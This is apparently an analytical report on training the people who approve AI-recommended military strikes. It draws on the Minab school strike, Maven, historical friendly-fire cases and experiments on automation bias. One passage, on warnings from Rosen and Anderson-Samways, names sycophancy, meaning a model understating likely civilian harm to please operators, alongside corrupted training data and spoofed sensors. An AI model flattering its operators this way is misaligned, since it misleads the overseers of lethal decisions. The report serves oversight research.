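According to the officials cited in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), American databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. They said at least some intelligence analysts had noticed the walls, the separate entrances and the markings of a playground, but these observations never reached the main targeting database. This fits earlier reporting by Just Security, which describes officers at Central Command preparing coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated data, reportedly without checking it against current images. The claim that the record was outdated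 has the most support of any about the internal process.

The role of AI is less certain. Bloomberg's sources said that the Maven Smart System included the site among the targets it recommended on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes relays their further claim that Maven had cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. But the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve the part of Maven powered by the language model Claude. The two reports are compatible, because Maven can recommend a target without a language model. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* records senior officials saying openly that Maven helped to identify priority targets in Iran, but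 they were speaking of the campaign as a whole. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the strike in March, Central Command would not comment on whether AI had played a part.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that a person had made the final call on the strike. This was his own assessment, but nothing in the published accounts contradicts it, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the strike. His statement settles very little, because there was never serious doubt that a person gave the approval, and it is still unknown how much that person checked.

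The staffing cuts are better documented than their effect. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon ended its main programme for reducing civilian harm, which had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the school before the strike, and the outlet linked their absence to the cuts. The link is plausible, but it holds only if a full team would have assessed the school in time, and nobody has published evidence for that.

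All these sources were anonymous, and people close to an inquiry can have reasons to prefer one explanation. Blaming the software, for instance, shifts some responsibility away from whoever approved the list. The inquiry's report would help settle which explanation is right. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and members of Congress had been demanding the findings since at least July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October the Pentagon had announced no release date.

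### What Minab means for training

Nobody has said publicly who approved the strike, what their screen showed or what courses they had taken. A trainer can still work from the best-supported part of the account. If that part is right, the software may have made no error of its own and accurately passed on an outdated record. In that case, a course on how computer vision mistakes one vehicle for another would not have helped.

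Stale records also mislead people who aren't using AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after intelligence officers mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved there about three years earlier, and the databases that should have caught the mistake still had its old address. Software like Maven may change how quickly an old record becomes a proposed target and how finished the proposal looks.

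Approvers can mistake repeated information for independent confirmation. For example, the map, the target file and the ranked list of recommendations may all label a site as an IRGC facility because they draw on the same database, in which case the three labels amount to only one confirmation. An approver would discover this by asking where each label came from. It would also help to ask whether any analyst has information that contradicts the record. According to Bloomberg's sources, some analysts had such information in the Minab case.

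Asking for the date of the newest image is probably the easiest check. At Minab, a recent image would have shown the walls and the playground. Whether approvers have time to do this for hundreds of targets depends largely on staffing, but they can at least start with the oldest records and with buildings next to a military perimeter.

Central Command has since worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg story. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source information and tightened the rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Maven still can't correct the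 authoritative databases, so a person has to.

These changes look sensible, and they might well have caught the mistake about the school. But once the software flags suspicious records, approvers will tend to assume that unflagged records are correct, which is how omission errors begin. Approvers need to learn what the flags look for and how often they miss problems. The published account of the changes covers software, data and procedures, but includes no new training or test for approvers.

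### Why a course on over-trust is not enough

The Vincennes crew disbelieved good data, the Patriot crews believed a bad classification, and at Minab, if the officials are right, somebody approved a stale record. Much of the current worry about AI in targeting concerns automation bias. A course designed to counter it would suit the Patriot crews well and whoever approved the Minab strike fairly well, but it could have made the Vincennes crew worse, because they needed to believe their instruments over one another.

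The Vincennes also shows that overruling the machine can be the dangerous choice. Overruling it is usually cautious when it recommends strikes, but the Vincennes crew rejected system data that pointed to an airliner, and people died as a result.

Teaching general suspicion also leads to mistakes in ordinary work. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the approver catches four of its ten errors but wrongly rejects two of its good recommendations. Together they get 92 cases right. If a course on the dangers of AI teaches the approver to catch seven errors but also to reject nine good recommendations, they get only 88 right. That change may be worthwhile if the errors caught are wrongful attacks, but the authority should choose it deliberately. A test should therefore include cases in which the software is right and a confident colleague insists that it's wrong.

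Authorities should be cautious about building a syllabus from disasters, because everyone who studies these cases knows how they ended, which makes the missed cues look more obvious than they were. Disasters also don't show how often approvers make the same mistake without causing harm, or how often they catch it. An authority should add near misses and good decisions to its material. For example, the captain of USS Sides judged the same airliner to be no threat, and his decision is as instructive as that of the captain of the Vincennes.

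None of the three cases covers the operator of an armed drone, either. The American strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 would help fill that gap. The crew and their commanders followed a white car for hours, took its driver for a militant and killed ten civilians. The Air Force inspector general reviewed the strike and attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias, which is close to what Fogarty described in 1988.

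Better design would prevent some of these mistakes more reliably than any course. A display can show whether an aircraft is climbing, and software can keep a target file locked until someone has looked at a recent image. The competences below cover what would still depend on the person. Each describes something an examiner can see or hear, because an examiner could not mark "understands the limits of the system".

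| Competence | Case | What an examiner should observe |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a trend from the instruments | Vincennes | Confirms the track number, reads out two altitudes with their times, and only then says whether the aircraft is climbing or descending |
| Testing the shared belief | Vincennes | Names an observation that would prove the team wrong and sends someone to check it |
| Judging a label against the situation | Patriot, the Tornado | Asks what could have launched the missile and whether the enemy has been using such weapons |
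| Using the time available | Patriot, the Tornado | States the last moment at which a shot would still work, and keeps checking until then |
| Predicting the system's next step | Patriot, the F/A-18 | States the current mode before giving an order, and says correctly what the order will cause |
| Checking the age and origin of evidence | Minab | Finds the date of the newest image, notices when several labels share one source, and sends back a file that is too old |
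| Noticing a missing review | Minab | Sees that nobody has assessed the risk to civilians and withholds approval until someone does |
| Getting a correction into the record | Minab | Reports a changed site to the database's owner, and confirms that the entry has changed before the next list goes out |

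## Experiments on whether approvers trust AI too much or too little

Testing approvers on every competence drawn from past attacks might not show whether they are more likely to trust the software too much or too little. If they tend to accept whatever it recommends, a course should spend most of its hours on wrong recommendations, but if they tend to ignore it, they need practice at recognising when to follow it. Researchers have tested this on students, civilians, cadets and serving soldiers, and have got opposite results.

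The worry about over-trust comes largely from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it monitored the systems less well than people who didn't. They missed events when it gave no alert, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when those contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct.

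Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied a task closer to targeting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to over-trust it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could lead wary people to trust AI too much. But the survey only compared people who already differed in what they knew, so it didn't test the effect of teaching them.

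### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the survey described it as either extensively tested for the job or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The main analysis uses only the five easier rounds, because in those all the features were visible enough for participants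 to check the advice against a guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent) for civilians.

These percentages understate how often wrong advice succeeded, because they include trials in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The researchers also modeled the wrong-advice trials alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, and estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. These are about double the raw percentages, almost entirely because the denominator is smaller. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had wrong advice, their 20 errors give a rate of 7.8 percent. The same calculation gives 18.0 percent for civilians.

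Even the higher figures can't be converted directly into the share of wrong recommendations that people catch. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft and then heard the AI make the same mistake had no reason to switch, so the trial doesn't count as automation bias even though the final answer was wrong.

The figures for trusting AI too little are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and they conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias in both groups. But the 516 cadet trials seem to include every easy round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet, since 236 cadets playing five rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about that many. Roughly 258 of those trials would have had correct advice, so the 229 counted as rejections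 would be 89 percent of them. The count probably includes cadets who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept their answer, which isn't aversion. A proper rate would cover only the rounds in which the person was wrong and the AI was right, and the published table doesn't separate those.

The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had a record of extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them, and the civilians hardly responded to either factor. (The paper's summary tables give switching rates about twice as high for both groups, so the ratios between rates are safer to use than the rates themselves.) Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. Giving more weight to a tested system would make sense in a real headquarters,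 but in this experiment a tested adviser was no more likely to be right than one still in testing, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting it more.

### Did training make the difference?

The researchers who studied West Point cadets write that the cadets' training appears to make appropriate use of AI more likely, but that their paper can't definitively prove it. Defense One's headline about the study, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), omits that caveat.

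Training is a plausible explanation. All West Point cadets learn about military technology and working with AI, and the academy's theme for the year before the survey was humans and machines. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge. They were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but less inclined to think it more accurate than people, which is roughly the attitude a course would aim for.

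But the West Point cadets and the civilians were not randomly assigned to their groups. The cadets had chosen a military career and passed a demanding selection process. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the civilians, and more of the cadets had studied science or engineering. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey, for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course marks.

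The dates also weaken the comparison. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time many people had seen chatbots give wrong answers confidently. The same civilians might have been warier if surveyed in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. That may be true of the average person, but the comparison group consisted of university-educated people under 26, who are among the most likely to have used the new tools.

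The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they got 77 percent right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing between friend and enemy. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so some of the civilians' apparent automation bias may have been sensible. The gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment accounts for only part of the difference in skill.

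Knowledge and experience of AI don't predict who followed wrong advice once the same model controls for which group a person belonged to. If AI education had protected the cadets, better-informed people in each group should also have made fewer mistakes. The knowledge quiz had only two questions, so this doesn't rule out the training explanation, but something else about West Point cadets, such as selection, motivation or a habit of checking, could explain the cadets' result equally well.

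Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests training could reduce automation bias, but added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The study is better evidence that automation bias varies between groups than that any particular course reduces it. To show that a course reduces automation bias, researchers would have to give it to a random half of a class and test everyone afterwards.

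### Soldiers who gave the software little weight

Experiments with military participants in Australia and Israel found no sign of over-trust at all.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 film clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which an unknown person approached. They could click a mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of real object-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong.

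The labels made no detectable difference to whether participants decided correctly, but what the person carried made a large one. In the series where someone came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera, participants did far worse with the camera. If the researchers' model is an ordinary logit, as its layout suggests, its estimates for the sharper footage imply correct decisions about 93 percent of the time for the rifle and 29 percent for the camera. That would mean most participants shot the person with the camera, trusting their own mistaken reading of the footage over the software.

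The labels may have had an effect that the experiment did not detect. The margin of error for correct labels is wide enough to include a change of about ten percentage points on a decision that people get right half the time. The researchers had also warned participants that labels could be wrong, and they suggest that some may have ignored the labels as a result. Still, there is no sign that correct labels helped, even though one would have been useful to someone about to shoot a photographer.

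The Israeli research is much larger. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They published the results in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The experiments compare intelligence from an AI with intelligence from human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

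*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the team found no evidence of automation bias. Neither the essay nor the study's abstract gives the size of the gap, so it's hard to say how much it would matter in a headquarters. Shereshevsky also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

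According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduced aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". Less aversion doesn't guarantee more thoughtful evaluation, because extra detail can raise approval of good and bad recommendations alike. A trainer would need to know whether the detail helped people tell them apart, but the experiments, as described, varied the source of the advice and the amount of detail, not whether the advice was right. The experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) did test responses to wrong advice, using mazes instead of targets. They suggest that explanations help people resist wrong advice mainly when they make the answer easier to check.

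The Israeli findings also seem inconsistent with reports from Gaza that operators approved recommendations from Lavender, a system that flagged suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. One reader of Schneier on Security wondered whether the soldiers behaved differently because researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues say instead that the early reporting was probably wrong about operators having only seconds, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, an individual's scepticism may have little effect once the organisation has decided how much checking to require, and an experiment on individuals can't measure the influence of that decision.

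Senior American officers also seem cautious, at least when surveyed. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in imaginary AI systems used in a major war. The survey randomly varied nine features, including the system's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians killed. On a zero-to-one scale, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. The officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control. In *Trust but Verify*, a summary for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko writes that service members question the merits of teaming humans with machines. But the officers surveyed didn't have to accept or reject a recommendation, and people don't always act on the trust they report.

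### People who reversed a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people trusted AI too much. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could change their answer, and then chose whether to fire a missile.

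When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and in 61.9 percent they made a decision about firing that went against their first identification. Their first identifications were right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. In a second experiment, with virtual robots that varied in how human they looked, people also reversed themselves in most cases of disagreement.

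Participants kept some ability to tell when their first answer had been right. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have dropped to about 46 percent, but it stayed above that. Initial confidence was 66 out of 100 among those who kept their answers and 49 among those who changed them. Participants were also less likely to change their answers when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies.

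Whether participants were foolish to listen to the robot is debatable. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question and both answers are equally likely beforehand, it makes sense to go with whoever is right more often. Participants were right 72 percent of the time, but they couldn't learn how often the robot was right because nobody told them the correct answers during the task. On average, they rated it as highly intelligent. Their mistake was to assume it was competent without evidence, and an approver could do the same with a newly installed system.

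In a later study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced an imaginary choice between sacrificing soldiers and sacrificing civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study doesn't replicate the drone experiment and can't show over-trust. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. But if robots and humans are about equally persuasive, much of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague.

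### Why the results conflict

The experiments asked different people to do different things, and counted different things as trusting too much.

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Accuracy of the advice | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | People in a simulated cockpit | Yes, on other instruments | Very high | Errors with and without the aid |
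| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and civilians | Yes, in the easier rounds | Random | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Dobos and colleagues | Trainee officers | Yes, on the film | Right and wrong labels mixed | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Partly, with added detail | Not the comparison | Approval on AI or human intelligence |
| Holbrook and colleagues | People in a simulated drone mission | No, only from memory | Random | Reversals after the robot disagreed |

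The results probably differ mainly because only some participants could check the AI's output for themselves. The Australian trainees had the film in front of them, and the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. In the drone experiment, the symbol had disappeared, so participants had only their memory of it, which they didn't much trust.

The difference between the two experiments is smaller than it looks, however. In the drone experiment, Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the robot disagreed with the person, while the 18.2 percent for civilians in the aircraft experiment also covers trials in which they had already made the same mistake as the AI. If the civilians' first answers were right about as often as during practice, they gave way in about 35 percent of disagreements with a wrong AI, compared with 58 percent in the drone experiment. For the cadets, the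 figure would be about 11 percent.

People don't always check a recommendation when they can. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants accepted recommendations that were noticeably wrong, and in one experiment they kept making the AI's mistakes after it stopped advising them. Approvers' opportunity to check varies with the job. A drone operator watching live video is in a similar position to the Australians. A battery crew looking at a classified track may be closer to the people in the drone experiment, because they may struggle to get at the evidence behind the symbol in the time available. A commander with a target file can check the evidence only if someone has put the original images in the file.

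Warning people that a system makes mistakes seems to do less than one might hope, and it doesn't help them identify which recommendations are wrong. The Australians heard that the labels could be wrong and apparently ignored the labels. But the robot in the drone experiment also told participants that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs, and most of them still deferred to it when it disagreed.

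Extra time didn't protect people either. Participants in the drone experiment could look at the final image for as long as they liked, while the cadets had seconds to identify each aircraft. Time is useful to an approver who has something to look up, but otherwise it only allows more thinking about the same uncertain memory.

High stakes appear to make people more cautious, though not always about relying on AI. The Israeli soldiers were most reluctant to rely on it when many civilians might die. Participants in the drone experiment were reminded that errors could kill children, but they still followed the robot. The reminder may have affected the direction of their errors, since they were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than the reverse. If the software in an exercise only ever recommends strikes, testers can't tell whether an approver who rejects its advice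 distrusts software or dislikes killing people. Including cases in which the software wrongly advises against a strike would help.

The findings also depend on how each study defines bias. The Israeli team looked for greater deference to AI than to human officers. By that test, a commander who approves everything from either source shows no automation bias. In the aircraft experiment, the same commander would make a commission error whenever they changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one. So "no evidence of automation bias" in one study and "overtrust" in another can both accurately describe people who don't check enough.

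The biggest gap in this research is evidence on people who are used to a system that is usually right. In the aircraft and drone experiments, the AI was right about half the time, and the sessions were far too short for anyone to get used to relying on it. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. The 1999 cockpit experiment is therefore closer to an approver's daily work in this respect than most of its military successors. It also measured omission errors, which the aircraft experiment couldn't do because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. A low error rate among people new to a mediocre AI is weak evidence of how they would behave after six months of using an accurate one.

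A more realistic experiment would give approvers a long run of mostly correct recommendations, let them check the original evidence, and plant a few errors, including people or buildings that the software fails to mark. If the software were wrong once in a hundred recommendations, each approver would have to judge about 500 to encounter five errors. That is far more than the ten or twelve trials in these experiments, and it would be hard to arrange outside a long exercise or the approver's normal work.

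## Teaching approvers what the system can and cannot do

Most people in those experiments knew almost nothing about how well their adviser performed. An approver can know much more if the people who tested the software share their results. A general course on AI can't replace those results, because performance differs from one system to the next.

### What a course on one system has to cover

An approver could misread every item on the screen of a modern targeting system, which might show a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. Rosen and Anderson-Samways use the example of such a screen in *AI Decision Support Systems* (2026) to argue that the Pentagon should teach operators and commanders how these systems fail.

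Training can start with the system's data sources. Maven draws on too many for anyone to learn them all, so a course can concentrate on those that determine whether a site counts as military. For each one, approvers can learn how old the newest entry is, how often the source is updated, and who can correct it.

Approvers also need a list of the terrain, seasons and sensors covered by the tests that measured the software's performance. If today's conditions aren't on the list, the measured error rate no longer applies, and the true rate is probably higher. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, give the example of a model trained on rural data and then used in a city without retraining.

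Approvers should learn the system's error rate for each type of target. Software that correctly identifies 98 percent of tanks but only 60 percent of pickup trucks would score 94 percent on a test set with nine tanks for every truck. An approver who saw only that score and spent the week looking at trucks would badly overestimate the software's accuracy.

Confidence scores need the most careful teaching. A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance that the label is right only if testers have found that about nine in ten labels with scores near 0.9 are correct. Scores that pass this check in one region can fail it in another where the objects are rarer. The score also applies only to the label, so approvers can't use a 0.9 for "military truck" to judge who is standing next to the truck.

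Finally, the approver has to know what the system can miss or get wrong. It can miss people under a roof or activity on a street that no sensor has covered recently. In their memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of spoofed sensor data, training data that an enemy has corrupted, and sycophancy, where a model tells operators what they want to hear, for instance by understating likely civilian harm. Researchers have seen these failures in experiments with advanced models, but the memo claims only that they could plausibly affect military systems. A course can teach approvers to ask for a human analyst's estimate when the software's looks convenient, and whom to call when something seems wrong, but it can't teach them to spot corrupted training data from the screen.

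### What a flag is worth

Suppose the software examines 1,000 buildings, of which 50 are lawful targets. It flags 90 percent of the lawful targets and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the other buildings. In a second district, 300 of the 1,000 buildings are lawful targets, and both percentages stay the same.

| | 50 lawful targets | 300 lawful targets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 45 | 270 |
| Wrong flags | About 48 | 35 |
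| Flags that are right | About 45 of 93 | 270 of 305 |
| Lawful targets missed | 5 | 30 |
| All buildings classified correctly | 94.8 percent | 93.5 percent |

The same software produces flags that are right just under half the time in the first district and nearly nine times in ten in the second, because the base rates differ.

The last row, which a briefing would probably quote, is misleading. The software looks slightly more accurate in the district where its flags are much less trustworthy, because most buildings there aren't targets and each non-target it leaves unflagged counts as correct. Software that never flagged anything would score even higher there, at 95 percent.

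As a shortcut, approvers can learn to multiply the odds that a building is a lawful target by 18 when the software flags it. The software flags 90 percent of lawful targets and 5 percent of other buildings, and 90 divided by 5 is 18. In the first district, a flag raises the odds from 1:19 to 18:19. In the second, it raises them from 3:7 to 54:7. The share of flags that are right is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of lawful targets flagged and *f* is the share of other buildings flagged.

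The base rate is hard to know. Staff can estimate it from earlier flags that analysts have since checked, but it changes. It is likely to fall during a campaign if forces strike the obvious targets first, so a flag in the third week may deserve less trust than the same flag on the first day.

The share of flags that are right also depends on the stage at which the approver sees them. If analysts discard three quarters of the wrong flags in the first district and keep all the right ones, the commander sees about 57 files, of which 45 are right. Instructors should therefore give commanders the figure for the files that reach them, and analysts the figure for raw detections.

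Knowing roughly how often a system fails doesn't stop people from following it when it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes students in a simulated cockpit whose computer gave correct instructions 94 percent of the time. The students underestimated its accuracy, putting it at 82 percent on average. They still followed an average of 3.9 of its 6 wrong instructions, although accurate gauges contradicted those instructions.

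### Warnings, and letting people see the system fail

Skitka then tested whether better training would help. In a second experiment, 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs, and the computer again gave six wrong instructions. Students told that they *could* check its instructions followed 3.84 of the wrong ones on average, while those told that they *must* check followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group, who were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, followed 2.59.

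Explaining the mistake worked better than ordering people not to make it. The explanation cut commission errors by about a third, a good result for a few minutes of talk, though these students still obeyed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. It did not reduce omission errors. Adding a second crew member, or the word "Verify" on the screen beside each instruction, reduced neither kind of error. A headquarters that adds a box for approvers to tick, confirming that they have checked the recommendation, shouldn't expect much from it.

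Practice with a system that visibly fails has produced larger effects. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter told trainees after each session how well they had detected faults.

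In the test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When it missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 percent, so after experiencing one failure the warned students did almost as well as the others. An approver who has only been warned might not learn the same lesson until an error by the system has led to a wrongful attack.

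But practice with missed alarms did not make the students more careful about diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, people who had practiced with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but looked no harder for problems when the aid raised no alarm. Approvers therefore need to see both kinds of failure, because a targeting course that shows them only mislabelled trucks would probably leave them just as likely to overlook a family that the software never marked.

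The best evidence on wrong advice comes from the same laboratory. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students work with a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had already seen it fail followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. All 88 had practised diagnosing faults by hand for hours and passed a test before they saw the aid, which may explain why even the second group did fairly well.

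Of the eleven students who made the mistake, five had looked at all the data they needed to avoid it, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the reading had been far too low. An instructor who only checks whether a trainee opened the image file would pass someone who misremembers it in the same way. Having the trainee describe the image aloud before accepting the label is a better check.

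*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, however, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is consistent with these results if "prevent" means "eliminate", since every method left some errors. But a fall from nine people in 44 to two is worthwhile. The larger doubt is how long the improvement lasts. These were students on a computer simulation, and the failure they learned from had happened the same day, whereas an approver may go months between the course and the first bad recommendation.

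### Making people answerable for accuracy

Approvers already answer for their decisions in law, but this may not motivate them enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat-identification task in which 52 students looked for targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors unless they were accountable for their performance.

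When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights in highly automated cockpits, however, making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, did check more. That could mean that feeling responsible makes people careful, or that careful people report feeling more responsible. Professionals may also already be about as accountable as they can be. Military approvers resemble the pilots more than the students, so reminding them that they are responsible seems unlikely to help much. What a headquarters measures may matter more, because approvers whose superiors count decisions per hour are accountable for speed.

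### Judging before the advice appears

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the software's output. In a targeting course, instructors would show trainees the image without the yellow box and ask what is there.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one condition, people saw its answer alongside the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs.

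People accepted wrong advice in 2.1 percent of all decisions when they saw the advice from the start, and in 0.9 percent when they answered before seeing it. But in a further 1.9 percent of cases, people independently made the same mistake as the AI, so there was no disagreement to alert them. Overall accuracy was about 92 percent with immediate advice and 93 percent with delayed advice, a difference too small to show which was more accurate.

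Calculations from the paper's figures also show that people changed their answers about 59 percent of the time when the AI contradicted them and was right, and about 16 percent of the time when it contradicted them and was wrong. They did distinguish good corrections from bad ones, but they still rejected about four in ten of the good ones.

People are even more stubborn in other tasks. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. People who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, but adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time when it was right. Berger and colleagues propose that people no longer choose whether to follow the AI. Instead, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides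 without having seen the advice. In their simulations, this beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average.

Copying that scheme into targeting unchanged would be a mistake. It gained because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the scheme did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, since the second person tended to make the same mistake as the AI and rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time. If wrongful attacks are the worst errors, performance when the AI is wrong matters most. A headquarters could keep the independent judgement but change the rule so that any disagreement stops the strike until someone resolves it. Judging first has a more modest use in teaching, where it shows trainees how their judgements differ from the software's and keeps them practising the skill they need to disagree with it.

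### Explanations and confidence displays

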